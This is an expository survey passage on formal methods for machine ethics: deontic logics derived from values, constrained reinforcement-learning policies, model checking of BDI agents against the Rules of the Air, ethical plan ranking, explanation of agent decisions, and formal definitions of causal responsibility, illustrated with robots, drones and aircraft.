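Another rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this as an obligation not to proceed unless all other cars have given way. They noticed that a car sliding into a junction can satisfy this only if the others give way, so the formula seems to oblige it to make them do so. They replaced it with the rule that a car must not proceed if it has not been granted the right of way. But this is logically equivalent to "the car has the right of way or does not proceed", so the same reasoning applies. The consequence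 is less troubling than it sounds, because DAU never obliges an agent to ensure something it cannot ensure, so a sliding car with no influence on the others has no obligation to make them give way.

They also added an obligation, absent from RSS, for the cars as a group to grant right of way to one of them. Without it, all the cars could wait forever. As in the corridor, the group obligation does not determine which car goes first.

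Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly criticize RSS for letting a car facilitate accidents between others, because it makes a car responsible only for accidents that it is involved in. For example, a driver might brake repeatedly, so that the car behind has to brake and is hit by a third car. They say that a car refrains from causing such an accident if it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately cause the accident. They interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining, which in stit logic is equivalent to causing the accident. Whether an action guarantees the accident is a fact about the action itself, so a car that could refrain but does not has taken an action that guarantees the accident.

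The equivalence is correct, but it does not fit the example of the braking driver. The formula describes an action that guarantees an accident whatever the other drivers do, whereas repeated braking only makes an accident more likely, since the third driver may stop in time. Expressing that would require probabilities, as in EAU. The example still points to a gap in RSS, since the rules as described do not cover such effects on other cars.

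### Obligations over a whole policy

EAU originally based an obligation on the agent's present action alone. Suppose B stays parked and A earns a larger reward the earlier it gets through. A's best action is to go, which gets it through immediately with probability 0.9. But under this definition A is not obligated to get through eventually with probability at least 0.99, because the histories that begin with "go" include some where A slips once and never tries again.

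Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore defined strategic obligations, which depend on what the agent's best policies guarantee if it follows them forever. A's best policy, to keep going until it is through, succeeds with probability 1, so A does have the strategic obligation.

Their checker computes a best policy by value iteration, deletes all other actions from the model and passes the reduced model to the probabilistic model checker Storm. If several policies are equally good, it picks one, whereas the definition requires all of them to guarantee the formula. The checker can therefore report an obligation that doesn't hold under the definition. In the original corridor with *p* = 1/7, for example, it would report that A ought to avoid a crash if it broke the tie in favour of waiting.

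The largest test used a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. The reported checks of strategic obligations each took 21 to 25 seconds. The formulas were about angles and positions and had no ethical content, so this was a test of speed. The checker computes the best policy itself instead of examining the one an agent has learned, so its result describes the agent's actual behaviour only if training has found the best policy.

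### Changing a policy to meet a requirement

If the policy with the highest reward breaks a requirement, the designer has to change the policy. The same 2024 paper describes a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in strong wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The hospital adds 10 points to the reward and every other location subtracts 1, so the highest-reward policy takes the shortest route, which passes over a playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

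A gradient shows how a small change in the policy would affect some quantity. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used one gradient for the expected reward and another for the probability of avoiding the playground. They tried following the average of the two, and also tried alternating, following the probability gradient while the probability was below 0.75 and the reward gradient otherwise.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
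|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the gradients | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

A simpler method, which mixed the highest-reward policy with the safest policy in various proportions, did not help. Every acceptable mixture earned less reward than the safest policy alone.

In another experiment, the agents did not know the rewards in advance. While they explored, a program called a "shield" blocked any action that would break the requirement. But agents that followed only the reward gradient never learned to avoid the forbidden places themselves. Without the shield, their learned policies met the requirement with an average probability below 0.2. With alternating gradients, the probability rose towards the required 0.75 but levelled out below it, so removing the shield would be premature.

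The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) starts from a policy that meets the requirement and improves it one state at a time. At each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability of meeting the requirement from that state above the required bound, and switches to the one with the highest value if that is an improvement. Makarova and Abbas prove that it stops at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve.

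A local optimum can be far from the best policy. In a model with six states, a robot had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best acceptable policy was worth 78.71. Choosing some actions at random can help the algorithm escape a local optimum, but in a second test on the same model, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

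The gap probably arises because the algorithm applies its test at each state, while the requirement concerns only the probability of reaching the target from the start. The best policy stops pursuing the target in some states and still reaches it half the time overall, but the algorithm rejects actions that abandon the target.

The same test can also be too lenient. Suppose a robot must reach a depot with probability at least 0.5. It gets to a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. From the junction, one road always leads to the depot, and a more profitable one leads there half the time. The algorithm as printed accepts the profitable road because the probability of reaching the depot from the junction is exactly 0.5, but from the start it is only 0.45. This example suggests that accepted changes don't always preserve the requirement, as the proof assumes they do. The final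 policy should therefore go through a separate model check.

### After a violation

Since DAU and EAU recalculate obligations at each moment, an obligation may disappear once an agent has violated it. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, it seems they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that DAU does not guarantee this, because after a bad choice the best remaining actions may not lead to a visit.

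Some obligations provably carry over if the agent acts optimally. If an agent ought to ensure that φ is true at the next step, and it takes a best action, then at that step it still ought to ensure φ. But by then φ is true whatever the agent does, so the obligation is trivial. After an agent violates an obligation, this logic gives it a contrary-to-duty obligation only if the values of the histories after the violation support one.

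For example, when a checkpoint carries a high reward, the drone ought to move there with a probability of at least 0.7. If it ends up north of its path, it ought to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. The researchers confirmed this by forcing the drone north and checking its obligations there. They call the move north a violation, but if the wind caused it, the drone did nothing wrong, because the direction it chose gave it the required probability of reaching the checkpoint.

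### Where the values come from

Faults in a value function carry over to the obligations derived from it. If the designer of the corridor assigns a crash a value of −10, EAU can oblige A to accept a crash risk of nearly one in seven. When the weights of the highway model changed, the logic permitted aggressive driving.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that every utility function already contains ethical and social values, and that checking makes these values explicit. For instance, a self-driving car may have an implicit permission to endanger others to protect its passengers, and other drivers cannot adapt to this if nobody knows about it. They also say that DAU and EAU do not commit anyone to a particular ethical theory, despite the word "utilitarianism" in their names.

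The highway case supports this reply, because the checker exposed the effect of the new weights. But people had to think of asking about aggressive driving and judge that the answer was unacceptable. Listing every obligation is impractical, since there can be more than 100,000 formulas even when they are short, and most obligations picked at random are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a search program that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting.

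They tested it with four computer science students, who examined an agent in a small grid with a cliff. At the end, the students gave the program's suggestions an average score of 66 out of 100, compared with about 13 for random obligations. The researchers acknowledge that the grid had no ethical content. The program also tended to return to facts that a student had already rated highly and to ignore others, so it might miss obligations that no one expects.

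A deeper problem raised by the work on changing policies is that, by EAU's own definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, because its best policy is to fly over it. The designers' requirement to avoid the playground comes from outside the reward function. Makarova and Abbas try to reconcile this requirement with EAU's definition by distinguishing the explicit reward for the mission from an implicit reward that would generate the obligation. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that maximize the implicit reward.

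But nobody has written down the implicit reward, and it may be impossible to define it step by step. Earlier work showed that no step-by-step reward can capture some LTL requirements, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. If so, someone would have to assign values to whole histories, using a logical criterion for which histories are good. They recognise that this is circular and seems to make the value function unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea of deriving obligations from values.

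A designer who can state a requirement as a formula can impose it directly, as the drone's designers did. Deriving obligations from values is more useful when the value function already exists and nobody is sure what it requires of the agent.

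## Verifying the program that chooses between plans

A designer who imposes a requirement on an agent still has to find out whether the agent's program meets it. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose checking the decision-making program itself. They ask whether the agent ever chooses an option that it believes will lead to something bad, rather than whether anything bad will happen.

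They give two reasons for the change. First, no model of the real world is precise enough to predict with certainty what an action will do. Second, people already judge each other this way. We consider a person's behaviour safe if they competently make the safest decision they can with the information they have, even if an accident follows. The change also distinguishes a robot that causes danger by accident from one that does so knowingly.

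Engineers can use model checking to verify that the agent's choices are right given its beliefs. They also need to find out how accurate those beliefs are, which requires tests and mathematical analysis of the sensors and control systems.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

This approach needs a program whose beliefs an engineer can inspect. A BDI agent is a program that chooses plans using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms are metaphors for entries in its memory. Beliefs are its stored information, which may be wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it is trying to bring about, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

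In Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, each plan has a trigger, a guard that must be true before the agent can use the plan, and a list of deeds. Robot A in the constructed corridor could have two plans:

| Trigger | Guard | Deeds |
|---|---|---|
| A has the goal of getting through | A believes that B is through | Go |
| A has the goal of getting through | A does not believe that B is through | Wait, then try again |

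The program repeats a reasoning cycle:

1. It reads its sensors and messages and updates its beliefs.
2. It selects one of its intentions.
3. If the intention needs a plan, it finds the plans whose trigger and guard match, and picks one.
4. It carries out the next deed, which may be a command to the motors, a new goal or a change to its beliefs.

Ordinary control software handles the details. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent chooses the destination and an autopilot flies there. The agent usually needs only to check whether a sensor value has crossed a threshold, so its choices are few enough to search.

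### Running every execution

Most model checkers check a model that somebody has written. Program model checking instead runs the actual program and covers all its possible executions. AJPF, the tool that Fisher and his colleagues use, extends a Java program checker from NASA.

Executions differ mainly in what the sensors report, so the researchers work out what information the agent could receive and have the checker try every combination. Each time A looks along the corridor, for example, its sensor may or may not report that B is through. The checker even tries sequences that make no physical sense, such as B getting through and then being back at its starting place. A program that passes will therefore behave as required whatever its sensors report. If it fails, the cause may be only reports that could never occur, and the engineer can then add an explicit assumption that rules them out.

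The requirements are LTL formulas with extra operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. Write Bel(*p*) for "the agent believes *p*" and Int(*p*) for "the agent intends *p*". For robot A, a sensible requirement is

G (*A goes* → Bel(*B through*)),

which means that A goes only when it believes that B is through. The two plans above might not satisfy it. If A reads its sensor again between choosing the first plan and moving, it may lose the belief and go anyway. The checker would return that run, and the programmer could fix the fault by making the choice and the move a single step.

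Now suppose the sensor reports that B is through while B is still waiting. A goes, B goes at the same moment, and they crash. The requirement holds on this run, because A did believe that B was through. To conclude that the robots never crash, the engineer also needs

G (Bel(*B through*) → *B through*),

which says that A never holds this belief wrongly. That is a claim about the sensor, and no check of A's program can establish it.

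*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes the general approach as replacing G ¬*bad* with G Bel(¬*bad*). It paraphrases the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but this is weaker than the formula. An agent that never reads its sensors satisfies the paraphrase, because it never believes that something bad is happening. The formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening, so it must at least form a belief. Neither version requires the agent's beliefs to be based on evidence.

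Some requirements only make sense in terms of what an agent tries to do. Nobody can prove that a satellite will always stay on its path, since a broken fuel line may push it off. Fisher and his colleagues instead verified that the satellite's agent responds to the problem:

G (Bel(¬*on path*) → F Int(*on path*)).

If the agent believes that the satellite has left its path, it eventually intends to return. There was also an attempt to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always get back onto the path. The proof failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request for the satellite to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the agent tried to go to two places at once.

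### The Rules of the Air

The largest test of the method concerns a simulated unmanned aircraft. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent called the Executive, which takes the aircraft from the airport ramp to its destination and back to a ramp. They checked the agent against 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots. Most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, which is what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

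One rule says that when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right. The corresponding property is

G (Bel(*intruder*) → F Bel(*emergency avoidance*)).

The formula requires that if the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula does not cover the right turn itself. Webster and colleagues rely on a separate route planner to choose the turn and on the flight control system to carry it out. They use the same formula for two other rules, one against flying dangerously close to other aircraft and one requiring the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision. The formula has no deadline, so a reaction after the collision would satisfy it. If the sensor misses the intruder, the property holds trivially. For these checks, Webster and colleagues assumed that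 the sensors are always accurate.

Another formula is stricter than the rule it represents. The rule forbids a pilot who cannot contact an airport by radio from setting off for it if the forecast there is bad enough. The formula requires such an aircraft to stay at the ramp forever, so it would count even a departure after the weather had cleared as a violation.

Seven of the airmanship properties address the risk that the agent misses a problem because it has stopped checking. The Executive requests information from each of its subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and the sensor for nearby aircraft. The properties state that it never stops making these requests, except that it may ignore the aircraft sensor while on the ground.

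Most of the properties held at the first attempt, but some failed. Webster and colleagues describe one failure, which involved fuel readings. The Executive was supposed to delete each reading eventually so that it would not use an old figure as a current one. It received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted readings at only two, so it could have stored two fuel readings at once and approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel.

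The checker found the violation in under six minutes, after 28 states. The researchers added the missing deletion to one plan and ran the check again. This time the agent passed, but the check took almost two hours for 365 states, or about 20 seconds per state, because the checker executes a real Java program. The property is still weaker than its purpose calls for, because it requires the Executive to delete every reading eventually, but not before the next one arrives. An agent that holds two readings for a while would also pass.

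Checking a rule that contains numbers requires a model of the physical world. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues added to their model the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and one intruder flying straight towards it. The rule held for every sensor range they checked between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator.

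| Source | Closest approach at a sensor range of 20,000 feet |
|---|---|
| First model, in which the aircraft turns instantly | 1,129 feet |
| Revised model, in which it turns gradually | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

All three figures are above 500 feet, but both models made the aircraft look safer than the simulator did. Adding physical detail also makes a check cover fewer situations. The simple version covers every sequence of sensor reports, while the detailed one covers only an intruder that approaches head-on at a fixed height and speed.

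### The least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues consider what an agent should do when it has no suitable plan left or has tried its plans without success. They assume that its normal plans are acceptable because these have already been checked against the Rules of the Air. In an emergency, the agent requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent then compares the plans using a ranking of these concerns.

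In one case, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. Another aircraft, with people on board, is crossing the runway ahead. The runway has lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. Concerns are ranked, and a higher rank means a more serious concern.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
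| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious concern that each plan violates. This concern has rank 2 for turning left, 3 for turning right and 4 for continuing, so the agent turns left. A program that only blocked unethical plans would reject all three.

If two plans are equally bad at the top rank, the agent compares them at each lower rank in turn and prefers the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ. This happens when the aircraft runs low on fuel and has nowhere safe to land. Landing in a field with people violates a rank 5 concern. Landing on an empty public road and landing in a field with power lines both violate a rank 4 concern, but landing near the power lines also violates a rank 3 concern, so the agent chooses the road.

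The researchers verified a third case, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The agent first turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) |
| Land immediately | Breaking the low-flying rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with aircraft (4) |

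The agent tries these in the order shown until the intruder has gone. During verification, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues verified a property which means, roughly, that if the chosen plan violates that concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

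These four properties do not fully establish that the agent picks the least bad plan. All four would still hold if the agent landed without first trying to return to base, because every concern that landing violates has rank 4 or lower and returning to base violates one of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish the full claim. They also had to add beliefs to the agent only for the check, which they consider undesirable because these beliefs could change how the program runs.

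### Wrong rankings and wrong labels

The proof takes the ranking and the planner's labels as given. If the planner overlooked the member of staff in the brake-failure case, turning right would seem to risk only damage to the aircraft, so the agent would turn right, towards the person, rather than left. A check of the agent's choices would find no fault, because it would still have chosen the least bad plan according to the planner's labels. The experiments used small planning programs that the researchers had written for each case, so nobody tested whether a real planner could produce the right labels.

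A mistake in the ranking has similar effects. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the program listing for the brake failure prints the four ranks in reverse order, probably by mistake, which makes damage to the aircraft itself the most serious concern. An agent that applied the comparison rule to those numbers would continue straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed. The paper claims only that the verified agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

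The labels also record only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely the violation is, so a remote chance of hitting someone counts as much as a near certainty. If A's planner in the corridor attached "crash" to every plan with any chance of a crash, A would avoid going first even if B almost never moved. If the planner ignored chances below one per cent, A might go first. The threshold would then determine A's behaviour, even though it isn't in the ranking. Expected act utilitarianism, which derives obligations from values, weighs such chances explicitly but needs a number for how bad a crash is.

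It is also unclear where a correct ranking would come from. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders, the people the system affects, for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. They also point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. This makes it hard to say what a checker should test beyond whether the program follows the ranking.

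### Rankings that depend on the situation

Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when an aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The agent in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* therefore has a separate list of ranked concerns for each phase of flight. The lists are all supposed to follow one general ranking, in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property.

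The lists do not always follow the general ranking. In the brake-failure case, damage to airport hardware counts as more serious than damage to the aircraft, the reverse of the general ranking. Turning left is best there under either order, but the order could change the decision if one plan damaged only the aircraft and another only the runway lights.

The method also assumes that the agent is in exactly one known situation at a time. Two situations might overlap, with one ranking concern *p* as less serious than concern *q* and the other ranking *p* as less serious than concern *r*. Neither ranking compares *q* with *r*, so the agent could not choose between a plan that violates *q* and one that violates *r*. For unfamiliar situations, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a place could have its own software agent that tells visiting agents which outcomes would count as harm there. This would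 work only if both agents understood the general concerns in the same way.

### Ethical properties during development

These methods check an agent after somebody has programmed it. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using ranked ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, including its training. They build on an earlier proposal that language models should learn values from the start of training rather than after acquiring their abilities.

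The comparison rule is much like the one for the aircraft, but uses priorities instead of ranks. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie. It needs no exception for lies that save lives, and it still records the lie as a violation. If two actions have the same violations at every priority, the program reports that the properties do not decide between them, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

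Drechsler and Plump suggest turning the program's verdicts into training examples and using unresolved ties to find gaps in the properties. A language model could also draft properties from policy documents for human experts to approve. So far they have implemented only the comparison of actions, in a short C program. They think it is unrealistic to verify everything inside a large language model with present techniques, so they would check parts such as its use of tools and memory. Training on verified examples would make bad behaviour less likely but would not rule it out. A guarantee would cover only actions that the checker examines before the system carries them out.

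Some properties can be "hard", which means the program rejects any action that violates them if another action does not. In the paper's example, the rule against discrimination is hard but the protection of life is not, so the program would choose an action that endangers a life over a discriminatory one that endangers nobody. Drechsler and Plump do not claim that this ordering is universally right, and they describe every guarantee as relative to the chosen properties and the model of the world.

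That model includes the descriptions of the actions. In another example, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. The program chooses the second only because its input already labels the first as manipulation. Something else has to detect manipulation in an actual conversation, and if it fails, the program may approve the manipulative answer even though its reasoning is correct.

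## Explaining behaviour and assigning responsibility

After a crash in the constructed corridor, the robots' owners will want to know why it happened and who is to blame. The models engineers use to check plans can help with both questions, but researchers use "explanation" for four different things.

| Explanation | What a program computes | What a listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A run that violates a requirement | How a failure can happen |
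| Strategy | A rule that secures the requirement whatever the others do | How an agent can succeed |
| Contrastive answer | The best plan that includes the alternative the listener asks about, and the requirements it violates | What the alternative would have cost |
| Cause | A choice on the actual run without which the outcome would not have occurred | What made the difference |

A counterexample proves that a plan is faulty, but it doesn't show which part is at fault. When B has a timeout, for example, the counterexample is a run in which A slips four times and then both robots go. An engineer could blame the timeout, the wet floor or A's persistence.

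The strategy "wait until B is through" shows how A can avoid a crash. No single run can confirm this, because the claim covers everything B might do. A single run also cannot explain why A is unable to force its way through on a dry floor, because it would rule out only one of A's strategies. That explanation has to be a rule for B, such as "do whatever A does", which B can follow if it knows A's deterministic strategy.

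### Why this and not that

People who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes an algorithm that works out what that alternative would have involved. The planner has LTL requirements with strict priorities, and weights determine the trade-offs among requirements of equal priority. The user asks "Why ψ?", where ψ is an LTL formula about what the agent did, and the algorithm answers in three steps.

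1. It checks that ψ is true of the agent's run. If not, the question rests on a mistake, and the algorithm returns the facts that show this.
2. It checks whether any run makes ψ false. If none does, the answer is that the alternative was impossible.
3. It adds "not ψ" to the requirements at the highest priority, plans again, and reports which requirements the actual run and the new run violate.

Suppose one program plans for both robots on a dry floor. Both should get through, and A has higher-priority orders to let B go first. The planner sends B through and then A. If somebody asks why A did not go first, the algorithm forces that order and finds a new plan. Both robots still get through, so the answer is that A would have broken its orders by going first. Without those orders, the new plan would violate nothing, and the only correct answer would be that the planner had picked one of two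 equally good plans.

Kasenberg and colleagues give the example of a robot in a shop that sells glasses and a watch. The robot should leave with as many items as possible but, more importantly, must not steal. It can afford only one item and buys the glasses. If a user asks why it did not buy everything, it answers that this was impossible. If the user asks why it did not leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. Asked how, it explains that it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and walked out with the stolen glasses.

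The answer depends on how the question is translated into logic. The formula printed for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" is probably a mistake, since it means that the robot left with nothing. That premise is false, so the first step would have ended the conversation by pointing out that the robot left with the glasses.

The algorithm needs a deterministic world, because it compares the actual run with a single alternative. On a wet floor, "A goes first" leads to many possible runs, and a bad result may be due to bad luck rather than a bad choice. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how to explain such cases. Their algorithm also takes time exponential in the number of requirements.

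There is little evidence on whether these answers help people. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), participants recruited online read dialogues with the system and found them easier to understand than dialogues with two simpler versions. But all three versions used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in how they phrased the answers. Kasenberg and colleagues warn against treating the study as support for the algorithm.

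### Which rules matter at which moment

An agent may be subject to dozens of rules, most of them irrelevant to what it is doing now. In *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, Brindise and Langbort (2023) give each rule a status at each moment of a complete, finite plan. A rule is active while the rest of the plan can still affect whether the plan obeys it. It is satisfied at its last active moment, and inactive after that or when its "if" part is false. A rule is violated if the plan breaks it.

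Suppose B slips once and then gets through, and A follows. The rule "A waits until B is through" is active until B gets through, and inactive when A goes. "Never crash" is active throughout. A rule that begins with "always" stays active to the end, so the user has to look at its parts to see when it matters. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that gets muddy must not enter the house until it has wiped itself off. The whole rule is active at all 12 steps, but its inner part, "do not go inside until wiped", matters only from step 2, when the robot steps in mud, to step 5, when it reaches the mat.

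In a larger example, a car with 21 rules slows down and moves to the left lane on three different drives. The method returns different rules each time. On the first drive the car is about to turn left, on the second it is entering a construction zone, and on the third another vehicle has pulled in too close ahead. The method leaves out rules about rain or open doors because their conditions are false at that moment.

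The "violated" status is less informative because it applies to the whole plan. "Never crash" counts as violated even at steps before the crash, so the user has to inspect the rule's parts to find when the crash happens. An active rule also need not be the reason for an action, since the car might have changed lanes anyway to save time. A better test of whether the rule caused the lane change would be to force the car to stay in its lane and plan again. Brindise and Langbort acknowledge that they do not explain choices made for optimality, and they did not test their explanations on users.

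### Explaining what a team has learned

Agents trained by trial and error have no list of rules to appeal to. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, explain their behaviour from a model built out of sample runs. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. The method turns the sequence of tasks into a formula of the form

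P>0 [F (*task 1* ∧ F *task 2*)],

which means that the team completes the tasks in this order with a probability above zero. The model checker PRISM tests it. If the formula fails, the program collects more samples, guided towards runs that match the start of the sequence, and tests again. If it still fails, the program compares the states in which the team completed a task with all the others and looks for the shortest condition that separates them. It then changes the question just enough to remove the first obstacle and looks for the next one, until it has explained them all. In the example, the team must put out the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

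A "no" may be wrong because the samples may have missed a rare run. It seems that a "yes" can also be wrong, although Boggess and colleagues state that it is always right. Their model records which robot has completed which task, but not the order in which the tasks were completed or where the robots are now. It can therefore join the beginning of one sampled run to the end of another, producing a run that the trained robots may never follow.

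The researchers tested the explanations on 88 participants, who saw why one plan was impossible and then judged whether another plan was possible. The comparison method explained only the first obstacle and could miss the need for cooperation. Participants answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly on average with the full explanations, against 0.6 with the comparison method. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would have given 1.3, so the comparison method's shorter explanations either misled people or left them unsure. At least some questions depended on facts that the shorter explanations left out, so the study mainly shows that people need those facts. Participants also rated the full explanations significantly higher on four of seven scales, including understanding and satisfaction, but not on reliability or trustworthiness.

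In these experiments the order of events was known. When each robot acts on what it can see, without a common clock, it may be unclear whether robot I finished its task before robot II finished another. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) represents each round as a diagram with arrows only between tasks whose order is certain. Tasks that several robots complete together link the robots' separate sequences. The explanations use "must" for conditions whose order is certain and "may" for the rest, as in "task B may need to be completed".

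| Study | Participants | Result against the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of what the team does | 20 | 4.25 against 3.1 correct answers out of 6; rated higher on one of seven scales |
| Answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions | 21 | Significantly more correct answers for all three kinds of question; rated higher on all seven scales |

Both groups of participants were small and came from university mailing lists, and the scenarios were simple. The search-and-rescue map for the "when" questions had four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions marked "may" and none marked "must". Such an answer is accurate about the uncertainty but hardly usable, and the participants never saw one like it.

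The program finds conditions that separate the successful states in the rounds from the others, so saying that a condition "must" hold can be too strong. If the robots always happened to tidy a shelf before fetching a parcel, tidying could appear as a requirement for fetching. To find out whether tidying is necessary, someone has to change that step and see what happens.

### Causes and shares

Under counterfactual causation, a choice in a model is a cause of an outcome on a given run if the outcome happens on that run but would not have happened had the choice been different and everything else stayed the same. "Everything else" includes the other agents' strategies and the results of chance. In the corridor crash, both robots went. If A had waited, B would have gone alone and they would not have crashed. The same is true with the robots swapped, so each robot's choice is a cause of the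 crash.

This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needs. Suppose a third robot, C, also uses the corridor, and the robots crash if at least two go at once. If all three go, no single robot could have prevented the crash by waiting, so the test finds no cause. A weaker test allows some of the other choices to be changed first. If C is made to wait, the crash depends on A's choice, so A's choice counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. The definition has to limit these changes, because enough of them can make almost any event count as a cause.

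De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, describe research on formal responsibility as fragmented. They list proposals based on structural equations (such as Chockler and Halpern's), game theory (such as Baier, Funke and Majumdar's), stit logic and ATL.

The Shapley value, from game theory, can divide responsibility among the causes. For a set of robots S, let *v*(S) be 1 if a crash happens when exactly the robots in S go, and 0 otherwise. If all the robots start out waiting and switch to "go" one at a time, a robot's marginal contribution is the change in *v* when it switches. Its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders.

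With two robots, the second one to switch always causes the crash. Each robot comes second in one of the two orders, so each bears half the responsibility. With three robots, the second one to switch again causes the crash, and each comes second in two of the six orders, so each bears a third.

These shares depend on treating "wait" as the normal choice for everyone. If A had orders to let B through, it is more natural to take B's move as given and ask only what A's departure from the rules added, which makes A's share 1. The calculation cannot determine which starting point is right.

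### Being able to prevent an outcome

De Giacomo and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a precondition for moral and legal responsibility. They define three forms of causal responsibility for outcomes described in a version of LTL for finite runs.

- An agent has *active* responsibility if its strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the environment does, and the outcome was avoidable. This is deliberative "sees to it that", applied to whole strategies.
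- It has *passive* responsibility if the outcome happened and another strategy would have prevented it, given what the environment's strategy was.
- Its passive responsibility is *inexcusable* if that other strategy also avoids the outcome in every case where the actual one does.

One example is a robot that looks after a plant on a day when it may rain. If the robot never waters the plant and the plant dies because no rain falls, the robot has no excuse, since watering the plant would have kept it alive in any weather. In a second case, the plant needs water exactly once, and the robot waters it in the morning before it rains in the evening. The robot could have prevented the double watering by doing nothing, so it is passively responsible. But it has an excuse, because doing nothing would have left the plant without water on a dry day.

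In the corridor crash, neither robot is actively responsible, because going does not guarantee a crash. Both are passively responsible without an excuse, because waiting avoids a crash whatever the other robot does. If both robots instead wait, neither gets through at the first step. On a dry floor, each could have prevented this by going, but going would have led to a crash if the other had gone too. Both are therefore responsible for this with an excuse. None of the three forms of responsibility covers an agent that only makes an accident more likely, such as the driver who brakes repeatedly.

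An investigator usually has a recording of what happened, but not the other agent's program. In that case, De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible if it could have prevented the outcome against at least one strategy for the other agent that fits the recording. This condition is easy to meet. Suppose B goes at every step and keeps slipping, so A misses its deadline, and A never uses its radio to ask B to let it pass first. A is passively responsible for being late because some program for B that fits the recording would have granted the request, even though B's actual program may ignore the radio.

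### If A could not see B

Whether A can use the common excuse "I didn't see it" after an accident depends partly on whether being able to prevent an outcome requires knowing how. Subjective ability requires this knowledge, unlike objective ability. The following three cases assume a dry floor.

| What happened | Could A have prevented it? | Did A know of an action that would? | Did A know its own action was risky? |
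|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot see whether B is through; both go and crash | Yes, by waiting | Yes | Yes |
| A's sensor wrongly reports that B is through; both go and crash | Yes, by waiting | Yes | No |
| B is through, but A cannot see this; A waits at the last step and is late | Yes, by going | No | Yes |

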